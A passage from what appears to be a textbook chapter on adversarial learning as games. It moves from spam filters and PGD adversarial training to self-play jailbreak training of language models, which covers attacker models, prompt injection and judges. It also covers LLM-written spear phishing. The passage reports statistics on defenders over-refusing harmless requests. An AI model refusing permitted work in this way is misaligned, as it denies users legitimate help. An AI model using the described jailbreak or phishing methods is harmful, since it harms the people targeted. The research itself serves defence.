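The Stackelberg games in the earlier section made the learner the leader. Kantarcıoğlu, Xi and Clifton (2010), in *Classifier evaluation and attribute selection against active adversaries*, reverse the order, as Liu and Chawla had done in 2009. The attacker first chooses how to transform the spam, and the learner then fits the best classifier to the result. Kantarcıoğlu et al. chose this order because a provider can adjust its filter whenever the mail changes noticeably. They also argue that the learner keeps an advantage because it decides before the game starts which features to monitor.

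One example from Kantarcıoğlu and colleagues is malware that sends spam from other people's computers. A detector raises an alarm if a computer sends more than a certain number of emails a day. The attacker can avoid detection by sending almost none, but then earns almost nothing, while a very low limit would flag too many ordinary users. The two sides may reach a point where neither wants to change, and the provider can check whether the detector still works well there. The researchers use this check to choose features, since a feature that works well at first may be useless in the long run.

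The cost of altering features strongly affects the attacker's profit. Kantarcioglu, Xi and Clifton simulated this with six features in *A Game Theoretical Framework for Adversarial Learning*, an earlier version of the work. They set the profit from an undisguised message that gets through at 1. Without any disguise, the attacker earned an average of 0.19 per message. Free disguises raised this to 0.50, but even a modest cost for changes kept it at 0.20. They suggest that this is why checking a sender's network address, which is expensive to change, helped more against spam than checking its words.

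Brückner and Scheffer object that letting the attacker lead reverses the learning problem. A filter has to classify mail that nobody has written yet. If the provider could see the transformed spam before fitting the filter, it could train on that spam and would not need to predict anything.

### Speed decides the order

Zrnic, Mazumdar and colleagues (2021) argue in *Who Leads and Who Follows in Strategic Classification?* that the side that adapts more slowly leads. If a filter stays in place for months, spammers have time to adapt to it, so the provider leads. If the provider retrains every couple of hours and spammers change their templates once a week, a new template is used almost entirely against a filter that has already adapted to it. A sensible spammer then chooses the template with that later filter in mind, and so becomes the leader.

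They prove that, if one side adapts fast enough relative to the other and both use suitable learning rules, play converges to the equilibrium in which the slower side leads. Neither side has to know the other's cost function, but the provider has to know roughly how fast the spammers adapt. The speed of adaptation can vary a great deal between settings. Kehrenberg and colleagues estimate that traffic adjusts to new route recommendations within hours, whereas loan applicants may take years to learn what a bank rewards.

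A provider that can choose its speed can therefore choose who leads. To see what this is worth, we can give the spammer in the telltale example a cost of

uq + 2(1 − u)²

The first term is the harm the filter does to the spammer, and the second is the attractiveness lost by avoiding the word. The spammer's best response to q is u = 1 − 0.25q, as before.

| Who leads | Weight q | Usefulness u | Provider's cost | Spammer's cost |
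|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody (stable point) | 0.80 | 0.80 | −0.32 | 0.72 |
| Provider | 0.67 | 0.83 | −0.33 | 0.61 |
| Spammer | 0.67 | 0.67 | −0.22 | 0.67 |

Both sides do best here when the provider leads, so the provider shouldn't retrain as fast as it can. A spammer who leads uses the word less than one who follows, knowing that the filter will then rely on it less, and this leaves the provider with a weaker clue. Other cost functions can reverse which order both sides prefer. Zrnic and colleagues prove that when the learner uses logistic regression and the other side wants the most favourable prediction, both prefer the learner to follow.

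To lead, a spammer must also be big enough to influence the next filter. Zrnic and colleagues treat everyone on the other side as a single player, and their real-world example is of ride-sharing drivers who coordinated, logging off together to push up fares and then logging back on. A spammer who sends a thousandth of all spam would hardly change the filter by giving up a good sales word, so each small spammer does better by responding to the current filter, and fast retraining then ends at the stable point. In the table, the provider's cost there is only 0.01 higher than if it led, but against one dominant botnet operator, the same retraining schedule could make it 0.11 higher.

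## Neural networks and language models trained against an attacker

Most of the filters so far have been linear, so the attacker's best rewriting often had a simple formula. A *neural network* passes its input through many layers of weighted sums, each followed by a nonlinear function, and there is usually no formula for the most damaging change. So the learner has to search for damaging changes repeatedly during training.

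### An attack inside every training step

The usual procedure is *adversarial training*. For a network that classifies photographs, it works like this.

```
repeat
    draw some training images
    inner step: for each image, search for the small change that raises the loss most
    outer step: adjust the weights to lower the loss on the changed images
```

During the inner step the weights stay fixed. The algorithm changes the pixels a little at a time in the direction that increases the loss, and moves them back if they leave the allowed range. A common limit is a change of 8 on the 0-to-255 scale of each colour value, which is hard to see. This search is called *projected gradient descent*, or PGD. The outer step is an ordinary training step. Together, the two steps are meant to achieve the min-max guarantee for changes within the limit.

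This attacker has no income and faces no penalty for changes within the limit. The attacker tries to cause errors and the learner tries to avoid them, so the game is zero-sum. But both steps use a surrogate loss instead of the error count, which creates a mismatch.

### A higher loss without an error

The network gives each class a score, converts the scores to probabilities, and outputs the class with the highest probability. The usual surrogate loss is *cross-entropy*, −log p, where p is the probability the network gives the true class.

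Minimising the loss is a sensible way to limit errors. When the network gets an image wrong, it gives another class at least as much probability as the true one. The true class then has a probability of at most one half, so the loss on that image is at least log 2, or about 0.69. If the average loss is 0.07, the network therefore gets at most about 10% of the images wrong.

Maximising the loss is a less reliable way to find errors. Suppose there are three classes and the attacker can change an image in two ways.

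| | True class | Second class | Third class | Loss | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First change | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.92 | Right |
| Second change | 0.45 | 0.55 | 0 | 0.80 | Wrong |

An attack that maximises the loss can choose a change that leaves the network's answer correct over one that has a lower loss but would fool the network. The network then appears to have withstood the attack. More classes make the problem worse. If the true class has a probability of 0.11 and nine others share the rest equally, the answer is right but the loss is 2.2.

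A spam filter doesn't have this problem because it has only two classes. The loss on a message rises whenever the probability of the true class falls, and the filter makes an error once that probability drops below one half. The change that raises the loss most is therefore also the one most likely to cause an error.

### Separate objectives for the two steps

Robey, Pappas and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Training Should Be Cast as a Non-Zero-Sum Game*, argue that the two steps need different objectives. The learner should keep minimising the cross-entropy, because it limits the errors. The attacker should maximise a *margin*,

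M_j = (score of wrong class j) − (score of the true class)

which is positive when the network prefers class j to the true class. The learner's problem becomes

min over w of the average loss on x + η\*

where η\* is the allowed change that makes the largest of the margins M_j as large as possible. This is a bilevel problem, like the Stackelberg game. In the three-class example, the largest margin is log(0.30/0.40) = −0.29 for the first change and log(0.55/0.45) = 0.20 for the second, so this attacker picks the second and finds the error.

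Robey and colleagues prove that if the largest margin any allowed change can produce is positive, that change causes an error, and that otherwise no allowed change causes one. A failed attack therefore proves that the network is safe only if the attacker has found the true maximum, and in a real network the search can get stuck at a local one.

The BETA attack runs a separate search for each wrong class and keeps the change with the largest margin. With ten classes, that takes nine searches per image instead of one.

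The two players now have different cost functions, but their aims still differ only in whether the answer should be right. A spammer who wants sales has a different kind of aim, and a better surrogate wouldn't remove that difference.

### Robust accuracy and overfitting

Adversarially trained networks often suffer from *robust overfitting*, in which accuracy on attacked test images peaks partway through training and then falls. Robey and colleagues used CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, to test whether the new objective prevents this. The table shows accuracy at the best point in training, chosen with held-out images, and at the end. MART is an earlier variant of adversarial training, and APGD is a more elaborate version of PGD. The number after each method is the number of moves in the inner search.

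| Training method | Untouched images, end | PGD attack, best | PGD attack, end | APGD attack, best | APGD attack, end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, 10 | 83.2% | 46.7% | 39.9% | 44.4% | 42.6% |
| MART, 10 | 77.2% | 49.1% | 41.1% | 45.0% | 42.9% |
| BETA, 10 | 85.3% | 45.7% | 45.4% | 44.3% | 44.1% |
| BETA, 20 | 81.7% | 50.0% | 48.7% | 45.3% | 45.3% |

Accuracy against the PGD attack fell by almost 7 points after its peak with PGD training, but by only 0.3 points with ten-move BETA training. A learner who stops training at the peak gets about the same robust accuracy with either method, so the new objective mainly helps a learner who doesn't stop early.

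Robey and colleagues conclude that robust overfitting comes from using the wrong surrogate. The evidence is suggestive, but it comes from one type of network and one image dataset. The size of the effect also depends on the attack. Against APGD, the PGD-trained network lost less than 2 points. At the end of training it did better against APGD than against plain PGD, which is odd if APGD is the stronger attack.

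BETA is also useful for testing trained networks. On nine of the most robust published networks, its estimates of robust accuracy were within 0.2 percentage points of those from AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks that uses more search steps and restarts. An existing version of APGD that, like BETA, aims at particular wrong classes matched BETA or did very slightly better on all nine. Researchers who test networks had found ways around the mismatch before the 2023 paper explained why they were needed.

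*Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) repeats the argument in a chapter based on the same paper, so it isn't independent confirmation.

### A language model that writes the attacks

A *language model* writes text in reply to a *prompt*. Developers train these models to refuse harmful requests, and attackers reword these requests until the model answers, which is called *jailbreaking*. Since 2025, several groups have trained a defender model together with an attacker model that rewrites requests. They use *reinforcement learning*, in which a judge, usually another language model, scores each attempt, and training makes high-scoring attempts more likely.

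A defender that refused every request would be safe but useless, so the training includes harmless requests, which the attacker rewrites to look suspicious. Refusing one of these is like a spam filter blocking a legitimate message.

*Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) introduces Self-RedTeam, a system in which a single model plays both attacker and defender. The defender gains reward for a harmless reply and loses reward for a harmful one. It also gains reward for choosing correctly whether to refuse or answer, and loses reward for choosing wrongly. The attacker's game reward is the negative of the defender's. If each part is worth 1, the rewards are as follows.

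| Request | Reply | Defender | Attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | Refusal | 2 | −2 |
| Harmful | Harmful answer | −2 | 2 |
| Harmless | Useful answer | 2 | −2 |
| Harmless | Refusal | 0 | 0 |

The attacker earns a bonus for preserving the intent of the original request, because it could otherwise turn a harmless request into a harmful one. Both roles also earn a bonus for keeping their private reasoning separate from what they show the opponent.

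In *MAGIC*, Wen, He and colleagues (2026) use almost the same rewards but train two separate models, because they think opposite goals pull shared weights in conflicting directions. The attacker's reward is the negative of the defender's, plus a bonus for correct formatting. The bonus depends only on what the attacker writes, so it is an M(x) term, and the best responses are still those of a zero-sum game.

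### What equilibrium would guarantee

Liu and colleagues prove that at a Nash equilibrium, the defender's reply to any prompt has a reward of at least zero, which they count as safe. They assume that a plain refusal earns exactly zero. The defender can therefore earn zero by always refusing, so its equilibrium reward can't be negative. If some prompt led to a negative reward, the attacker would switch to it, and the strategies wouldn't be an equilibrium.

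Wen and colleagues point out that this guarantees safety only on average, so the defender might usually give a good reply to a prompt but occasionally a harmful one. They use a *subgame perfect* equilibrium, in which the defender gives a best reply to every possible prompt, including prompts the attacker never sends. The defender then never gives a reply with a negative reward, because refusing would be better.

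This second argument doesn't depend on the attacker's reward, because a defender that replies optimally to every prompt is safe against any attacker. But real training only approximates such a defender, using the prompts the attacker writes, so the reward that determines those prompts still matters. Both guarantees also depend on the judge, because they count a harmful reply as safe if the judge labels it safe.

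### Opposite or separate rewards

*Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (Paulus, Kulikov and colleagues, 2025) rejects the zero-sum reward. Its judge compares two replies to a harmful request and prefers the better *deflection*, meaning a safe reply on a related subject. If the attacker were rewarded for worse deflections, it could win by making the defender produce gibberish, and would have little reason to look for prompts that lead to harmful answers. The loss-maximising image attack has a similar fault, since it can raise the learner's loss without causing the failure that matters.

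In the AdvGame system, the attacker's goal is instead to make the defender treat a harmful request as harmless, or a harmless one as harmful. The table below gives invented scores for three possible replies to a harmful request.

| Reply | Defender | Zero-sum attacker | AdvGame attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good deflection | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| Harmful answer | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Gibberish | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The zero-sum attacker is equally happy with gibberish and a harmful answer, while the AdvGame attacker wants only the harmful answer.

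The objection applies less to Self-RedTeam's rewards. If the judge labels gibberish as neither harmful nor a refusal, the attacker gets 0 when a harmful request produces gibberish and 2 when it produces a harmful answer. Gibberish is a bigger problem on the defender's side, because the defender would earn 2 for answering a harmless request with it. Penalties for drifting from the original model discourage this.

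By contrast, *Be Your Own Red Teamer* (2026) argues that a zero-sum reward stabilises training and prevents solutions in which both players' scores rise together. Its judge scores replies from 1, for a refusal or safe redirection, to 5, for full compliance with a forbidden request. Gibberish would presumably score low, so the attacker has little reason to elicit it. Zero-sum training can therefore make sense if the players compete over the harm done, but it makes less sense if they compete over how well the defender did its job, because an attacker can make the defender perform badly without causing harm.

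*GPT-Red* (2026) also gives the attacker and defenders separate rewards. Its attacks include *prompt injection*, which hides instructions in material the model reads while working. The attacker earns a reward only if it causes a valid failure, while the defenders earn theirs by resisting the attack and completing their original task. If an attack fails but keeps a defender from completing its task, both sides can miss out on reward.

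Paulus and colleagues argue that their game has a unique equilibrium, because the defender's best reply to a prompt doesn't depend on how often the attacker sends it. That is true if the defender's input includes whether the original request was harmful, but in practice the input is only the rewritten prompt. If a novelist and a criminal could both have written that prompt, the best reply depends on how common each is. The same problem arises in spam filtering when an advertisement looks like a newsletter.

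### Attack success and refusals

Paulus and colleagues compared AdvGame with Self-RedTeam on two small open models, Qwen2.5 (7 billion parameters) and Llama 3.1 (8 billion). The table shows results on WildJailbreak, a collection that includes disguised harmful requests and harmless requests worded like jailbreaks.

| Model | Training | Attacks that succeeded | Harmless requests answered |
|---|---|---|---|
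| Qwen | Original | 69.6% | 100% |
| Qwen | Self-RedTeam | 41.1% | 98.4% |
| Qwen | AdvGame | 8.5% | 94.4% |
| Llama | Original | 58.6% | 98.8% |
| Llama | Self-RedTeam | 11.5% | 72.8% |
| Llama | AdvGame | 6.4% | 69.9% |

AdvGame stopped the most attacks on both models but also refused the most harmless requests. If a harmful answer and an unnecessary refusal are equally bad, AdvGame is better than the original model on Qwen when more than about 8% of requests like these are attacks, and on Llama when more than about 36% are. If a harmful answer is ten times as bad, the thresholds fall to about 1% and 5%. In spam filtering, by contrast, blocking a legitimate message is usually considered worse than letting spam through.

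Most of the extra refusals on Llama were of requests that resembled jailbreaks. XSTest includes harmless requests that sound alarming, such as how to kill a Linux process, and the share answered on it rose from 84.4% to 88.0%. Paulus and colleagues think their Llama attacker was too weak to write enough convincing harmless prompts for the defender to train on.

Self-RedTeam may do better on Llama than this comparison suggests. Paulus and colleagues trained their own copy from the public code, and it answered 72.8% of the harmless requests. Liu and colleagues reported that their version answered 93.6%, though more attacks succeeded against it (21.4%). The two groups used different judges, but differences in training probably matter too. One of Liu and colleagues' Llama versions, which did not use private reasoning, answered only 52.8%.

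A defender that resists almost every attack can still be of little use if it rarely answers harmless requests. Paulus and colleagues also tested LifelongSA, an earlier method that trains an attacker and a defender in turn, on a similar Llama model. The WildJailbreak attacks succeeded 0.1% of the time, but the model answered only 11.2% of the harmless requests.

AdvGame protects better against readable jailbreaks than against arbitrary strings of characters. When other programs searched for readable jailbreaks against the trained Qwen defender, they succeeded for 7% to 10% of harmful requests, compared with 37% to 40% against Self-RedTeam. A program that searches for strings of characters, readable or not, succeeded 25% of the time against AdvGame and 23% against Self-RedTeam. The AdvGame attacker has to write readable text, so the defender never trains on unreadable attacks.

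### Which part of AdvGame helped

Besides using different rewards from Self-RedTeam, AdvGame trains two separate models, and its judge compares pairs of replies instead of scoring them one at a time. It also generates the training prompts and replies with a running average of recent versions of each model, which smooths out sudden changes. Paulus and colleagues removed or replaced some of these parts one at a time on Qwen. The table shows the share of attacks that succeeded on WildJailbreak and on HarmBench, another collection of harmful requests.

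| Version | HarmBench | WildJailbreak |
|---|---|---|
| Full AdvGame | 4.7% | 8.5% |
| Attacker never learns to attack better | 5.1% | 16.6% |
| Judge scores replies one at a time | 14.1% | 30.8% |
| No running average | 19.9% | 49.5% |
| Self-RedTeam, for comparison | 16.8% | 41.1% |

Without the running average, AdvGame did worse than Self-RedTeam, even though it still had separate rewards. Training the attacker made less difference than either the running average or the judge's method of comparison. None of these tests changed only the attacker's reward, so they don't show how much the separate rewards helped.

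The closest comparison with Self-RedTeam is a version of AdvGame that has separate models and rewards but is trained on single scores with a more similar algorithm. On Qwen, attacks succeeded 14.9% of the time on HarmBench and 22.3% on WildJailbreak, and the model answered 93.6% of the harmless requests. This is a small improvement over Self-RedTeam on HarmBench and a larger one on WildJailbreak, but the model refused more harmless requests. The number of models and the rewards both changed, so either could be responsible.

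There is better evidence that a learning attacker helps. Liu and colleagues compared Self-RedTeam with a defender trained only on fixed attacks, using a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model. They also trained both on ordinary answers from the original model to preserve conversational ability. WildJailbreak attacks succeeded 37.2% of the time against Self-RedTeam and 50.5% against the other defender. Self-RedTeam answered slightly fewer harmless requests (96.9% compared with 98.8%).

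Both groups trained on plain requests from WildJailbreak and tested on disguised requests from the same collection, so their models may do worse on requests from elsewhere.

### Attackers that repeat themselves

An attacker model can earn a high reward by finding one tactic that works and repeating it. When Liu and colleagues trained an attacker against a defender that never changed, the attacker used a single tactic in 86.3% of its attacks. When the defender learned too, no tactic accounted for more than 30%, presumably because each one stopped working once the defender had trained against it.

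Training both sides doesn't always prevent this. *DACE* (2026), which builds on the game of Wen and colleagues, describes attackers that settle on a few successful tactics and defenders that forget how to handle earlier attacks. It rewards the attacker for variety and keeps a pool of old attacks for the defender to train on. Li, Vorobeychik and Chen kept old examples of disguised spam in a filter's training data for a similar reason.

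The defender can also learn so quickly that the attacker has few successes to learn from. To prevent this, *Learning to Attack and Defend* (2026) trains the attacker first. It also adds measures to balance the defender's safety against its usefulness.

*CHASE* (2026) also trains both the attacker and the defender. Its defender reduced the average score on a measure of harmful answers by 43.2% across five kinds of attack that it had not trained on. It refused none of the standard harmless requests, but did refuse some harmless ones that involved fiction or role-play. Many jailbreaks use the same framing, so the defender may also refuse harmless requests from novelists.

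### Phishing written by a language model

A spammer can also use a language model to write mail. Changing "pills" to "p1lls" makes an advertisement less convincing, but a language model might find a new wording that sells just as well. This would lower the manipulation cost, so rewriting would be worthwhile more often.

*LLM-Stackelberg Games* (Zhu, 2025) models *spear phishing*, a related problem in which the attacker sends a fraudulent message tailored to one person. The attacker moves first, choosing instructions for a language model that writes the message. The recipient, also represented by a language model, sees the message and either clicks on a link in it or ignores the message. The recipient wants to avoid malicious links but also loses something by ignoring a genuine message, so the game is general-sum.

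The attacker doesn't know how the recipient reasons, so it starts from a set of guesses, such as that the recipient responds to deadlines or distrusts unfamiliar links. It chooses instructions that work well under its current guess, compares the predicted clicks with the observed ones, and adjusts the guess. In equilibrium, the instructions are the best available given the guess, and no other guess in the set is closer to the recipient's real behaviour.

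Zhu gives an illustrative success rate of 25.4% per message. This is the product of two assumed probabilities, a 94% chance that the attacker's model writes a certain message and a 27% chance that the recipient clicks on it. The calculation also assumes that nobody clicks on any of the other 6% of messages. The paper offers a way to describe spear phishing, but it includes no experiment with real readers and so provides no evidence of how often spear phishing works.

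The model also has no spam filter. A provider needs to know both how often such a message gets through and how often people respond to it. Suppose a filter delivers 30% of carefully personalised messages and 27% of readers click, while it delivers 90% of bland messages and 5% of readers click. The personalised messages then succeed 8.1% of the time and the bland ones 4.5%. A study that measured only evasion would rank the bland messages as more dangerous. A study that showed the messages directly to readers would rank them correctly but overstate the success rate of the personalised ones more than threefold.

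If the model included a filter, the order of moves would also matter. Zhu makes the attacker the leader because the recipient reacts to a message that already exists. But a provider choosing a filter would still be the leader, as in the Stackelberg prediction game.
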